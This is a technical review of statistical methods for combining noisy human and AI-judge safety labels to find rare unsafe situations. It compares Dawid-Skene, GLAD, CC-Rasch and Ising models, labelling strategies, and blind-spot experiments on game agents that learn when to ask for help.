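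Pooling can reduce accuracy when the raters come from two distinct groups. On a dataset from the online game Phrase Detectives, Paun and colleagues found that the hierarchical model was 89 per cent accurate and the ordinary Dawid–Skene model was 94 per cent accurate. A few skilled players supplied most of the labels and many weaker players supplied the rest, so a single average described neither group. A team that mixes safety experts with crowdworkers should probably give each group its own average.

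Having only ten unsafe situations still limits what pooling can achieve. Even if the team knew which situations they were, 15 hits in 50 labels would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.19 to 0.44 for the average hit rate. If each rater labelled only one unsafe situation, the labels would also give almost no information about how much the raters differ, so the estimated spread would depend heavily on the prior.

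### Seeding with known unsafe situations

The most direct way to learn a rater's hit rate is to include situations that experts have already judged unsafe. If all 50 raters labelled the same 20 of these, the team would pay for 1,000 extra labels on top of the original 5,000. Each rater would then have about 21 labels on unsafe situations instead of one. The estimate would still be rough, because a rater who caught six of the 20 could have a true hit rate from about 0.15 to 0.52.

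Liu and Wang describe how a search engine company did this with the people who rated its search results. Each ordinary result went to only one rater, because labels were expensive. The company secretly mixed in a small monitoring set that every rater judged. A few senior experts provided the reference answers for it. One monitoring set had 48 items and 6,008 ratings from 148 raters.

In the model, the seeds' posterior probability of being unsafe stays at 1. They should count toward the hit rates but not the prevalence. If the software counted them as ordinary situations, 30 of 1,020 would be unsafe and the estimated prevalence would be almost three times too high.

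Seeds can also make raters seem better than they are. Experts may choose textbook examples that are easier than the unsafe situations in the real data. Raters may also become more alert, because unsafe situations now make up about 17 per cent of their work instead of 1 per cent. In Epping and colleagues' experiment, people missed fewer cancerous cells when the test included more of them. Spreading the seeds over a longer period would reduce this effect, and drawing them from real incidents would make them more realistic.

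Knowing the error rates does not make a vague label more informative. When Zhang and Martinez revealed the true labels of 10 per cent of items, the average error in the estimated prevalence fell from 12 percentage points to 3 in the settings where the constraint held, partly because they chose the revealed items to match the true mix of classes. The ranking of the remaining items got slightly worse. If raters object to safe situations almost as often as to unsafe ones, expert labels for other situations cannot show whether a given situation is safe. However, the team can use a small expert-labelled sample to detect this problem before paying for thousands of labels.

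### Oversampling suspicious situations

Seeding measures the raters but doesn't find new unsafe situations. A team can find more of them by collecting extra labels where they are likely, such as on chatbot replies that users reported or at places where a driver braked hard.

Suppose a log contains 100,000 situations, 1 per cent of them unsafe. A crude screen marks 5,000 as suspicious, and 10 per cent of those are unsafe. The other 95,000 contain the remaining 500 unsafe situations, or about 0.5 per cent. If the team labels 500 random situations from each group, it can expect to find about 53 unsafe ones, compared with about ten in a random sample of 1,000 from the whole log.

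The prevalence in this sample is about 5.3 per cent, so the team has to correct it before describing the whole log. It can estimate a prevalence for each part and weight each by that part's share of the log:

0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.53% = 1.0%

The posterior probabilities need the same correction. With a hit rate of 0.3 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02, a situation with one "unacceptable" label out of five has an 18 per cent probability of being unsafe if the model uses the sample's overall prevalence of 5.3 per cent. If the model uses a separate prevalence for each part of the sample, the probability is 30 per cent for a suspicious situation and 2 per cent for an ordinary one.

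Hui and Walter's method for estimating error rates from only two raters also requires two parts with different prevalences and the same error rates. But the error rates may differ between the parts. A screen based on user complaints would probably select the most obvious unsafe replies, along with safe replies about alarming topics, which could raise both the raters' hit rate and their false-alarm rate. The team would also have only two or three unsafe situations from the ordinary part of the log, which contains half of all unsafe situations, so its estimate for that half would be very uncertain.

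### Adding labels where the model is unsure

A team can also start with a few labels per situation and add more where the posterior probability is close to the cutoff for flagging. Paun and colleagues found that accuracy rose when they excluded the items with the least certain inferred labels, which suggests that many of the errors are in those items.

In the original 1,000-situation example, 26 situations had two "unacceptable" labels out of ten, and each had about a 44 per cent probability of being unsafe. Giving each of them five more labels would take 130 labels, compared with 5,000 for the whole set. If none of a situation's five new labels were "unacceptable", its probability of being unsafe would fall to 13 per cent. One "unacceptable" label would raise it to 76 per cent, and two to 98 per cent.

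Choosing situations this way does not bias the model, as long as the choice depends only on labels already in the data and the team keeps all of those labels. Fitting the model to the new labels alone would greatly overstate how common unsafe situations are.

The method cannot help with an unsafe situation that nobody has objected to. With five labels and a hit rate of 0.3, nobody objects to 17 per cent of unsafe situations. At a prevalence of 1 per cent, each of these has only a 0.2 per cent posterior probability of being unsafe, so it would never get another label. Some of the extra labels should therefore go to randomly chosen situations that the model classifies as safe.

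### What happens with only 50 items

In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) measured how well the Dawid–Skene model performs as a dataset shrinks. Five AI judges rated the quality of news summaries, dialogue replies and translations, and Ahn combined their ratings in several ways. The table gives the rank correlation between the combined ratings and human ratings, where 1 means both rank the items in the same order.

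| Dataset | Items in full set | Plain average, full set | Dawid–Skene, full set | Plain average, 50 items | Dawid–Skene, 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 1,600 | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.526 | 0.529 |
| Dialogue | 360 | 0.672 | 0.695 | 0.668 | 0.678 |
| Translations | 19,725 | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.402 | 0.399 |

The Dawid–Skene model beat a plain average on all three full datasets, but with 50 items it lost most or all of its lead. When Ahn repeated the test with 30 random panels of five judges, the plain average was better on every dataset at 50 items.

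Ahn attributes this to the confusion matrices having too many cells to fill. On a five-point scale, each judge's matrix has 25 cells. For the summaries, a quarter of the cells had fewer than five observations in the full dataset, and this rose to 86 per cent with 50 items.

This evidence is about quality ratings by AI judges, where no class is as rare as unsafe situations often are. Data on unsafe situations can be too scarce even though safety labels have only two values and each matrix therefore has only four cells. At a prevalence of 1 per cent, a random set of 50 situations has a 60 per cent chance of containing no unsafe situations, in which case it can't be used to estimate a hit rate.

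Ahn's method, AGORA, did better on small sets, partly because it needs only five parameters per judge on a five-point scale. With two possible labels, it would need two parameters per judge, the same as the Dawid–Skene model, so that advantage would disappear.

### When one label per item is better

Research on comparing classifiers seems to recommend against labelling items repeatedly. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that a team with a large enough label budget is most likely to identify the more accurate of two classifiers by labelling many items once each. Taking a majority vote of three labels per item makes the expected gap between the classifiers at most 1.5 times as large, whereas using the same number of labels on three times as many items reduces the effect of chance by a factor of about 1.7, the square root of three.

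That works because random label errors average out over a test set, so individual labels can be wrong. But a team looking for unsafe situations needs to know which items are unsafe. With one label per item, the team has only the share of "unacceptable" labels from which to estimate three unknowns, the prevalence of unsafe situations and the two labelling error rates. Even if the team already knew these rates, at a prevalence of 1 per cent one "unacceptable" label would raise the probability that an item is unsafe to only 13 per cent.

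Dorner and Hardt also assume that every label is more likely to be right than wrong, which is false for unsafe situations when the hit rate is 0.3. Suppose one classifier identifies every situation correctly and another classifies everything as safe. They differ only on the unsafe situations, where 70 per cent of the labels match the second classifier. With one label per situation, a larger test set would make the second classifier more likely to score higher than the first.

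## Allow for hard situations and for raters who share mistakes

The Dawid–Skene model can give wrong results even with plenty of data if its independence assumption fails. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two reasons why it can fail for medical tests. Tests that measure the same thing tend to make the same mistakes, and every test may miss mild cases more often than severe ones. Safety raters can share mistakes in the same way, and some unsafe situations are harder to recognise than others.

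### Two labels with the evidence of one

In the 1,000-situation example, a situation with two "unacceptable" labels out of ten has a 44.5 per cent probability of being unsafe. Suppose that two of the ten raters always give the same label because one copies the other. If both objections come from this pair, the situation has really received nine judgements, only one of them an objection. The odds that it is unsafe are then

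(1/19) × 15 × 0.714⁸ ≈ 0.053

or a probability of about 5 per cent. That is close to the 3.7 per cent for a situation with one "unacceptable" label out of ten. The table shows what the model would miss if it used the correct hit rate and false-alarm rate but ignored the copying.

| Source of the two "unacceptable" labels | Safe situations | Unsafe situations | True share unsafe | Model's posterior |
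|---|---|---|---|---|
| The copying pair | 16.2 | 0.9 | 5% | 44.5% |
| Two raters who judge separately | 9.2 | 10.4 | 53% | 44.5% |

Giving each rater a separate confusion matrix does not solve this and can make it worse, because raters who agree with each other look accurate. But a team can often spot copying from how often two raters object together. Two independent raters in the example would both object to about five of the 1,000 situations, while the copying pair would both object to 34. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, suggest a check of this kind, for agreement between raters that the estimated true labels do not explain.

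Double counting makes a model overconfident, and overconfidence is common on real data. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) compared confidence with accuracy on 39 sets of human labels. The Dawid–Skene model's confidence was off by 13.6 percentage points on average and usually too high. The majority's share of the vote, read as a probability, was off by 12.0 points and usually too low. The study does not show how much of the overconfidence comes from dependent raters, since its theory assumes independence.

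The researchers used temperature scaling, which adjusts every probability by a single factor fitted to items with known labels, to reduce the Dawid–Skene error to 5.9 points. It pulls probabilities towards one half, so a setting that lowers 99 per cent to 91 per cent also raises 1 per cent to 9 per cent. When unsafe situations are rare, most posteriors are near zero, and the same correction could greatly exaggerate the danger in hundreds of safe situations.

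### Unsafe situations that few raters recognise

Differences in difficulty can distort the model's estimates even if no rater influences another. Suppose 25 of the 50 unsafe situations are obvious, with a hit rate of 0.55, and the other 25 are subtle, with a hit rate of 0.05. The average hit rate is still 0.3. Fitting the pooled Dawid–Skene model to the expected label counts gives these results.

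| | Model's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 2.5% | 5% |
| Hit rate | 0.55 | 0.30 on average |
| False-alarm rate | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| Recall with a cutoff of one half | 97% | 49% |

The model has put the subtle unsafe situations in the safe class because their labels look much more like those of safe situations than those of obvious unsafe ones. It therefore finds half of the unsafe situations but estimates that it has found nearly all of them. The label counts don't reveal this error, because the fitted model predicts each count to within about one situation.

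Difficult safe situations cause the opposite error. If raters object to harmless replies about poisons as often as to dangerous replies, the model will class both as unsafe, and no method that uses only the labels can separate them.

### GLAD and CC-Rasch

GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties) estimates how difficult each item is as well as how able each rater is. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues introduced it in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009) for labelling large collections of images. The probability that rater r labels situation i correctly is

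σ(αᵣβᵢ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here αᵣ is the rater's ability, and βᵢ is a positive number that is larger for easier situations. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 55 per cent of the time when β is 0.1. Difficulty therefore lowers the accuracy of a rater with positive ability towards 50 per cent, but never below it. A rater with an ability of zero always guesses, and one with negative ability is usually wrong.

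GLAD gives a rater the same accuracy on a safe situation as on an unsafe one of equal difficulty. It therefore cannot describe raters who recognise 98 per cent of safe situations and 30 per cent of unsafe ones. If all raters have the same positive ability α, then u "unacceptable" and a "acceptable" labels multiply the odds of danger by

e^(αβ(u − a))

Under GLAD, if raters are equally able, three "unacceptable" labels and seven "acceptable" ones make the exponent negative whatever the difficulty, so the labels always lower the estimated probability of danger. Under the Dawid–Skene model, the same labels gave a 94 per cent probability of danger. GLAD gives different weights to raters of unequal ability, but it still counts each rater's "unacceptable" exactly as much as that rater's "acceptable".

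Simulations in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) indicate that estimating separate error rates for each class can make aggregated labels more accurate. With three labels per item and errors that depended on the true class, the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates these rates, recovered 88.1 per cent of true labels, compared with 79.4 per cent for a majority vote. Weighting votes by each rater's overall reliability did no better than the plain majority vote.

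CC-Rasch (Class-Conditional Rasch) combines difficulty with separate accuracies for each class. Singer and colleagues proposed it in their July 2026 paper on imbalanced labels. It extends the Rasch model of 1960, which describes how students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions affect their answers. If the true class is k, the probability of a correct label is

σ(αᵣₖ − βᵢₖ)

Each rater now has one ability for safe situations and another for unsafe ones, and each situation has two difficulties. For example, a rater with an ability of 3.89 on safe situations and −0.85 on unsafe ones has a false-alarm rate of 0.02 and a hit rate of 0.3 at a difficulty of zero. The hit rate falls to about 0.05 for an unsafe situation with a difficulty of 2 and rises to 0.54 for one with a difficulty of −1. CC-Rasch can therefore represent both the obvious and the subtle situations in the example above.

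A situation's difficulties are easier to include in a model than to estimate. Ten labels give very little information about a situation's two difficulties, especially as nobody knows which class it belongs to. If no rater objects to a subtle unsafe situation, its labels look just like those of an easy safe one. CC-Rasch handles this by partially pooling the difficulties towards an average for each class, so its results on sparsely labelled situations depend heavily on its priors. Singer and colleagues prove that each M-step has exactly one solution, but that does not guarantee that EM reaches the best overall fit.

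### How the methods did on real labels

Singer and colleagues tested these methods on 33 real datasets. They report that 16 have two classes, but 22 appear in their detailed results, and the published averages match those 22. In the table, recall is the share of the rarer class that each method found. The last two columns cover the eight two-class datasets in which the common class is at least three times as large as the rare one.

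| Method | Recall, all two-class datasets | Recall, eight imbalanced datasets | Macro F1, same eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.732 | 0.732 | 0.75 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.811 | 0.803 | 0.76 |
| GLAD | 0.720 | 0.776 | 0.77 |
| PLAT | 0.859 | 0.881 | 0.65 |
| CC-Rasch | 0.859 | 0.888 | 0.68 |

The F1 score for a class combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that belong to the class. Macro F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores. PLAT and CC-Rasch found more of the rare items than the other methods, but their macro F1 was lower than the plain vote's. The figures here are averages of the paper's detailed results.

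GLAD's overall recall is slightly below the vote's because of one dataset, TREC, in which people judged whether documents were relevant to a search. GLAD found 8 per cent of the rarer class there, compared with 43 per cent for the vote. Without TREC, GLAD's overall recall would be slightly higher than the vote's.

#### Toxic comments

The Jigsaw comments are the closest of these datasets to safety labelling. The precision figures below are estimates based on the recall, the macro F1 and the ratio of about six non-toxic comments to each toxic one.

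| Method | Recall | Macro F1 | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.916 | 0.975 | nearly 100% |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.970 | 0.982 | 97% |
| GLAD | 0.976 | 0.971 | 93% |
| CC-Rasch | 0.959 | 0.918 | 78% |
| PLAT | 1.000 | 0.743 | 43% |

Here the Dawid–Skene model found nearly two-thirds of the toxic comments that the vote missed and raised few false alarms. PLAT found every toxic comment, but more than half of the comments it flagged were not toxic.

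The definition of "toxic" may favour the majority vote. Balasubramanian and colleagues counted a Jigsaw comment as toxic if at least half of its human raters called it toxic, so a majority vote of the same raters is correct by definition. If the July comparison used a similar definition, we can learn little from its Jigsaw results about dangers that most raters overlook.

#### Where Dawid–Skene did no better than a vote

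On two-class datasets with fewer than five labels per item, the Dawid–Skene model's average recall was 0.681, compared with 0.686 for the vote. This is only weak evidence that the model needs more labels, because the detailed results include just four such datasets and the model did better than the vote on three of them.

The fourth dataset, Loneliness (Older Adults), has 19 common items for every rare one and about five labels per item. The Dawid–Skene model found 60 per cent of the rare items, the vote and CC-Rasch each found 80 per cent, and PLAT found them all. These figures are all multiples of 20 per cent, so the dataset may contain only five rare items, and the Dawid–Skene model may have missed just one more than the vote. That is too little evidence to prefer either the Dawid–Skene model or the vote for sparse labels.

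### Better ranking or a lower cutoff

A method can raise recall by flagging more situations. To be more useful than a vote with a lower threshold, it must also rank unsafe situations higher than the vote does. PLAT applies one threshold to the share of "unacceptable" labels, which leaves the vote's ranking unchanged, yet it has the same average recall as CC-Rasch. Recall alone is therefore not enough to show that modelling difficulty helped.

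CC-Rasch's results on the eight imbalanced datasets look much like the effect of a lower cutoff. It had higher recall than the Dawid–Skene model on seven of them, but lower macro F1 on all eight. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the recall on the two classes, was also slightly lower, at 0.802 against 0.814. On a few datasets with nearly equal classes, CC-Rasch beat the Dawid–Skene model on both recall and F1, which is better evidence of an improved ranking. In one of these, raters looked for statements about treatment in medical texts.

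For every 100 rare items in the product-matching dataset, the published scores imply that the Dawid–Skene model flagged about 78 items, 64 of them correctly, while CC-Rasch flagged about 214, 82 or 83 of them correctly. A fairer test would be to lower the Dawid–Skene cutoff until that model also flagged 214 items, then count the rare items among them. If there were more than 83, the Dawid–Skene model's ranking would be better at that number of flags, even though its published recall is lower.

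Researchers could repeat this comparison at every cutoff by plotting precision against recall for each method. A safety team only needs the part of the curve that matches the number of situations its experts can review. If they can review 200, the team should compare how many unsafe situations each method puts in its top 200. Singer and colleagues report recall, balanced accuracy and F1, but no measure of ranking.

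The same problem affects their comparison with methods that learn from known answers. They estimated Dawid–Skene confusion matrices from items with true labels and found that CC-Rasch, which used no true labels, still had higher recall on the most imbalanced datasets. They conclude that difficulty matters as well as raters' abilities. That is plausible, but a more lenient cutoff could also produce higher recall.

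### Modelling shared mistakes

Medical statisticians have studied dependent errors for decades, because doctors often have several imperfect tests and no perfect one. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* describes the two most common approaches. A fixed-effect model adds terms for tests that tend to agree. In a latent-trait model, each patient has an unobserved characteristic, such as disease severity, that affects several test results.

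For safety labels, a latent-trait model might use

P(rater r objects) = σ(ηᵣₖ + λᵣzᵢ)

The first term, ηᵣₖ, is how readily the rater objects to situations of class k. The second adds a feature of the situation, zᵢ, that influences rater r by an amount λᵣ. If zᵢ measured how alarming the topic was, for instance, a high value would make many raters object even to a safe reply. The model would then treat their objections as overlapping evidence.

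Balasubramanian and colleagues use an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, to represent dependence between pairs of raters. Write Jᵣ = 1 if rater r objects and 0 otherwise. For each true class, the probability of a set of labels is proportional to

exp(Σ hᵣJᵣ + Σ WᵣₛJᵣJₛ)

The first sum is over raters and the second is over pairs of raters. A positive W means that two raters tend to object together. If the W values are the same for safe and unsafe situations, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the dependence. If the W values differ, agreement between two particular raters is itself evidence about whether the situation is safe.

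In an extreme case, every rater objects to half of the safe situations and half of the unsafe ones, but the raters nearly always agree with each other on unsafe situations and split on safe ones. A model that assumes independence would extract no information from the labels, while one that accounts for agreement could correctly classify nearly every situation if there were enough raters.

Their worked example shows how large the error can be with only three raters. The first and third usually agree, but on one item the first votes 0 while the other two vote 1. Assuming independence gives a 97 per cent probability that the true answer is 1, even with each rater's correct error rates. The correct probability is 4 per cent, because this combination of votes is 25 times as likely when the true answer is 0. The example is contrived, since the first and third raters are usually wrong and these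 votes occur on only about one item in 400.

The method also did better on real items judged by six AI models. On 4,000 toxic and non-toxic comments, the most flexible Ising model was 79 per cent accurate, compared with 72 per cent for a weighted vote that assumes independence and 69 per cent for a plain majority vote. But the researchers sampled comments across all levels of toxicity, so this does not test the method on rare cases. AI judges may also share more mistakes than people do, because they often have similar training data and receive the same prompt.

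An Ising model would be hard to fit to an ordinary crowd. Six judges form 15 pairs, but 50 raters form 1,225. If each of 1,000 situations gets five labels from randomly chosen raters, two raters will, on average, both label about eight situations. At a prevalence of 1 per cent, we would expect fewer than one pair in ten to have both labelled an unsafe one. A latent-trait model needs far fewer parameters, and a team can also restrict pairwise terms to raters it suspects of sharing mistakes. *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records* took this approach with four algorithms for finding pneumonia cases, adding dependence between only some of the pairs.

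### Why the labels may not reveal the right model

A more realistic model helps only if the data can show which kind of dependence is present. Albert and Dodd (2004) showed in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* that the data often can't. According to an NIH summary of their work, the estimated error rates depend heavily on the assumed form of dependence, but the competing models are nearly impossible to tell apart. *Latent Class Analysis*, an article on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that this problem is typical with ten or fewer tests. Most safety datasets have no more than ten labels per situation.

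In the earlier example of obvious and subtle situations, two different models predict nearly the same labels. In one, the prevalence is 2.5 per cent and the hit rate is 0.55. In the other, the prevalence is 5 per cent and half of the unsafe situations are almost invisible to raters. Only the second model implies that 25 dangerous situations remain unflagged.

With only three raters, estimating separate error rates already uses all seven independent frequencies in the data, leaving none for estimating dependence. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the standard estimates for three tests and concludes that they "clearly have no basis" when independence fails. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, point out that adding dependence terms can leave too little information for a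 unique estimate.

A few reliable answers can help where a more elaborate model cannot. According to the NIH summary, Albert and Dodd added true disease status for a small percentage of cases in a follow-up paper, and the estimated error rates then barely depended on the assumed form of dependence. In the example with subtle situations, experts who checked 200 random unflagged situations would find about five unsafe ones, while the fitted Dawid–Skene model would predict almost none. The team would then know that the model was wrong, but not which other situations were unsafe.

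### Errors that depend on whom a reply mentions

Raters can also share mistakes about a particular kind of situation. In *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) study errors that vary with a sensitive feature, such as whether a comment mentions a group that faces discrimination. Here the same raters apply different standards to different comments, which is a different problem from disagreement between groups of raters.

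Suppose the raters in the 1,000-situation example have a false-alarm rate of 0.02 on most safe replies but 0.15 on safe replies that mention a minority. A majority vote would almost never flag either kind. A threshold of three "unacceptable" labels out of ten, which worked well before, would flag about 0.1 per cent of the ordinary safe replies and 18 per cent of those that mention a minority. Lowering the threshold to catch more dangers can therefore make the raters' bias show up in the final labels.

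Majority votes can also enlarge such a bias when objections are common. If each of nine raters independently objects to 50 per cent of one kind of comment and 60 per cent of another, a majority flags 50 per cent of the first kind and 73 per cent of the second. In the researchers' simulations with mostly competent raters, voting amplified differences between groups when there were fewer than 15 raters.

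Estimating a separate confusion matrix for each kind of reply can correct this if there is enough data. With a prevalence of 5 per cent and a hit rate of 0.3 for both kinds, three "unacceptable" labels out of ten imply a 94 per cent probability of danger for an ordinary reply, but only about 10 per cent for a reply that mentions a minority. A model that pooled the two false-alarm rates would give both replies the same probability.

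Splitting the data also leaves fewer labels for each estimate. On a subset of 5,000 Jigsaw comments, with a median of four labels per comment, a majority vote had a higher F1 score than a model whose group-specific error rates came from true labels. The researchers attribute this to reliable raters who had each labelled only a few comments.

They also propose FairCrowd, which adjusts the cutoff for each group until the shares of comments flagged in the two groups differ by no more than a chosen amount. FairCrowd requires no true labels, but equal shares can be the wrong goal for a safety filter. If replies about one group really are more often unsafe, equalizing the shares would mean missing some dangerous replies about that group or wrongly flagging safe replies about the other. Expert labels for a sample from each group would show whether the difference comes from the replies or from the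 raters.

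## What the blind-spot experiments show about collecting labels

The method of collecting labels determines which situations have any labels to aggregate. Ramakrishnan and colleagues collected labels in five ways in their blind-spot experiments, which they published in 2018 and extended in 2020. They combined the labels with the Dawid–Skene model and trained a classifier to tell an agent when to ask for help. Programs rather than human raters produced every label, demonstration and correction, so we can learn a lot from the experiments about which situations get labelled but very little about how people judge them.

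### Two games with a hidden feature

In the first game, Catcher, fruit falls from the top of the screen and the agent moves a paddle along the bottom. All the fruit is good during training, and the agent earns more points the closer the paddle is to it. In the version that stands in for the real world, some of the fruit on the right side is bad. The agent should move away from bad fruit and loses 100 points for being directly underneath it. But the agent perceives only positions, so it can't tell whether fruit on the right is good or bad.

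The hidden feature in the second game, Flappy Bird, is the pipes' material. In training, the agent learns to fly high and swoop down through the gaps. In the real version, low copper pipes cause heavy winds, so the agent should fly low as it approaches them.

The simulated judge has access to the hidden feature. To build it, the researchers trained another agent on the real version of each game and used it to work out how many points each action would eventually lose compared with the best one. A strict judge accepts only the best action, while a lenient judge also accepts smaller mistakes, up to the 95th percentile of points lost in Catcher and the 70th in Flappy Bird.

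The judge decides which actions are unacceptable, so changing the judge also changes the true labels. Scores under the two judges therefore measure success at finding different sets of situations.

### Five ways of collecting labels

| Feedback | How situations come up | When the label is "unacceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| Random, judged | At random | The judge objects to the agent's action |
| Random, mismatch | At random | The agent's action differs from the best one |
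| Demonstrations, mismatch | An expert program plays | The agent would have acted differently |
| Demonstrations, reviewed | An expert program plays | The actions differ and the judge objects to the agent's |
| Corrections | The agent plays until the judge steps in | The judge objects to the agent's action |

The two random schemes are included for comparison, since nobody could realistically supervise a car at randomly chosen moments. They make it possible to separate the effect of false alarms, which come from mismatches, from the effect of leaving some situations out.

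### From labels to a classifier

The researchers first use the Dawid–Skene model to estimate the true labels, fixing the false-alarm rate at zero if the judge has assessed the agent's own actions. They then train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on these estimates, weighting each by the Dawid–Skene model's confidence in it. The forest can predict danger in unlabelled situations only if the danger is related to something the agent perceives. For example, a car that can't recognise an ambulance might still learn to be careful around large white vehicles.

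Weighting by confidence discards some evidence of danger. In the 1,000-situation example, the fitted model gave each of 26 situations with two "unacceptable" labels a 43 per cent probability of being unsafe. Each would enter the training data as "safe" with a weight of 0.57. Entering each one twice, as "unsafe" with a weight of 0.43 and as "safe" with a weight of 0.57, would add the equivalent of 11 unsafe situations to the 32 that the model flags.

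The researchers oversample the unsafe examples, repeating them until the two classes are the same size, to keep the forest from labelling everything safe. That makes the forest's probabilities too high, so they use another 30 per cent of the data to choose a cutoff at which the forest flags the same share of situations as the Dawid–Skene model estimated to be unsafe. With an estimate of 5 per cent and 300 held-out situations, the forest would flag the 15 with the highest scores.

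If the estimated prevalence is right, this rule produces as many false alarms as misses, which makes sense only when the two are equally bad. If the estimate is too low, the agent asks for help too rarely, no matter how well the forest ranks the situations.

### Coverage mattered more than false alarms

The researchers compared the Dawid–Skene model with a majority vote and with a classifier trained on all the separate labels. They used the two mismatch schemes in Catcher and averaged 25 runs. On randomly chosen situations, the Dawid–Skene model clearly beat both alternatives with either judge. The majority vote labelled most situations safe because "acceptable" labels were much more common. On demonstrations, the Dawid–Skene model still did well with the strict judge. With the lenient judge, it only matched the majority vote, though both did much better than the classifier trained on separate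 labels.

The table gives F1 scores for classifiers trained on the Dawid–Skene results in Catcher. "Seen" situations had labels and "unseen" ones did not.

| Feedback | Strict, seen | Strict, unseen | Lenient, seen | Lenient, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, judged | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Random, mismatch | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations, mismatch | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
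| Demonstrations, reviewed | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

On random situations, mismatches worked as well as direct judgements, so the Dawid–Skene model evidently handled the false alarms. But switching from random situations to demonstrations, with the same kind of label, lowered the score on seen situations from 0.997 to 0.487 under the strict judge and from 0.837 to 0.209 under the lenient one.

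Corrections were better than demonstrations only with the lenient judge. A strict judge redirects the agent whenever it departs from the best action, so the agent ends up in much the same situations as the expert. A lenient judge lets the agent get closer to danger before stepping in, so the corrections provide labels where the agent is likely to need them.

Reviewing the demonstrations removed every false alarm, but under the lenient judge the score fell from 0.209 to 0.084. The expert had rarely been near a bad fruit, so hardly any "unacceptable" labels remained after the review, too few for the Dawid–Skene model to estimate the prevalence properly.

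### Danger that the labels never covered

The researchers next let each agent play the real version of the game and ask for the best action whenever its classifier predicted a blind spot. These are the results for Flappy Bird.

| Agent | Reward, strict | Asked, strict | Reward, lenient | Asked, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |
| Never asks | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
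| Demonstrations, mismatch | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| Demonstrations, reviewed | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |
| Corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |

With the lenient judge, the agent trained on reviewed demonstrations did worse than one that never asked for help. In the demonstrations, the expert flew low from the start. The agent would have acted differently there, but the judge considered its actions acceptable at that stage, so the review marked these situations safe. The agent therefore climbed without asking for help and reached a height at which the expert had never flown near copper pipes. The researchers don't explain why it scored lower than the agent that never asked. The 57-point gap is smaller than a single penalty for flying high, and the table has no margins of error, so the gap could be partly due to chance.

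The unreviewed demonstrations helped because their false alarms happened to occur in situations that led to danger. In Catcher, the expert moved away from a bad fruit while it was still far off. The agent would have moved towards it, so the mismatch marked a harmless situation as unsafe. The agent asked for help there, moved away as instructed and never reached the dangerous area. Reviewing inferred labels is still worthwhile, but a team that does so should also check that it has labels from places where the agent would go on its own.

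Aggregation cannot fill such a gap, as the formula for the posterior probability shows. If a situation has no labels, u and a are both zero, every label factor equals 1 and the formula reduces to

q = π / [π + (1 − π)] = π

The model therefore gives every unlabelled situation the same probability of danger, the prevalence estimated from the labelled situations. An expert who avoids danger makes that estimate too low.

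Suppose 50 of 1,000 situations are unsafe, and demonstrations cover 600 of the 1,000, including only six of the unsafe ones. Even if aggregation recovered every true label among the 600, the estimated prevalence would be 1 per cent. The team would expect about four unsafe situations among the other 400, but there would be 44. Collecting a hundred more labels for each of the 600 would not correct this estimate. A classifier might recognise some of the 44, but only if the agent perceives them as similar to the six.

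### Adding labels near danger

Corrections also leave a gap in the labels, because the judge steers the agent away before it gets into serious trouble. An agent that starts a game close to a bad fruit has no labels to learn from. Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2020) fill this gap by predicting where the agent would have gone. They use the correction data to estimate which situation follows each action, then copy every "unacceptable" label a few steps forward along the predicted path.

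In Catcher, adding copied labels worked about as well as letting the agent enter dangerous situations and labelling what happened, which would be unacceptable with a real car. It also brought the reward in Flappy Bird closer to that of an agent that always asks. However, the copied labels are guesses, and some will mark safe situations as dangerous. A team that adds them should not keep the false-alarm rate fixed at zero, because the model would then treat each wrong guess as proof of danger.

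In Catcher, adding more corrections to an initial 250 demonstration labels considerably raised the F1 score on seen situations, and the agent earned more points. Flappy Bird agents also earned more points when corrections supplemented 1,000 demonstration labels. A team that already has recordings of good drivers could therefore benefit a lot from letting the car drive itself under supervision for a limited period.

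Human corrections would be less precise than the simulated ones. People take time to react, so the car may already be in the next situation when they object. The software would then have to determine which action prompted the objection.

### Why varied demonstrations gave better labels

The expert in the first experiments always took the best action. In the 2020 paper, the researchers also tried an expert that chose at random among all acceptable actions, and an agent that had not finished training. The results below are for Catcher with 50,000 labels. Accuracy is the share of situations that the Dawid–Skene model classified correctly.

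| Expert | Agent's training | Accuracy | F1, seen | Reward | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action | Complete | 0.477 | 0.134 | 44.9 | 29% |
| Any acceptable action | Complete | 0.929 | 0.628 | −9.7 | 15% |
| Best action | Incomplete | 0.388 | 0.333 | 53.9 | 51% |
| Any acceptable action | Incomplete | 0.944 | 0.481 | 17.7 | 9% |

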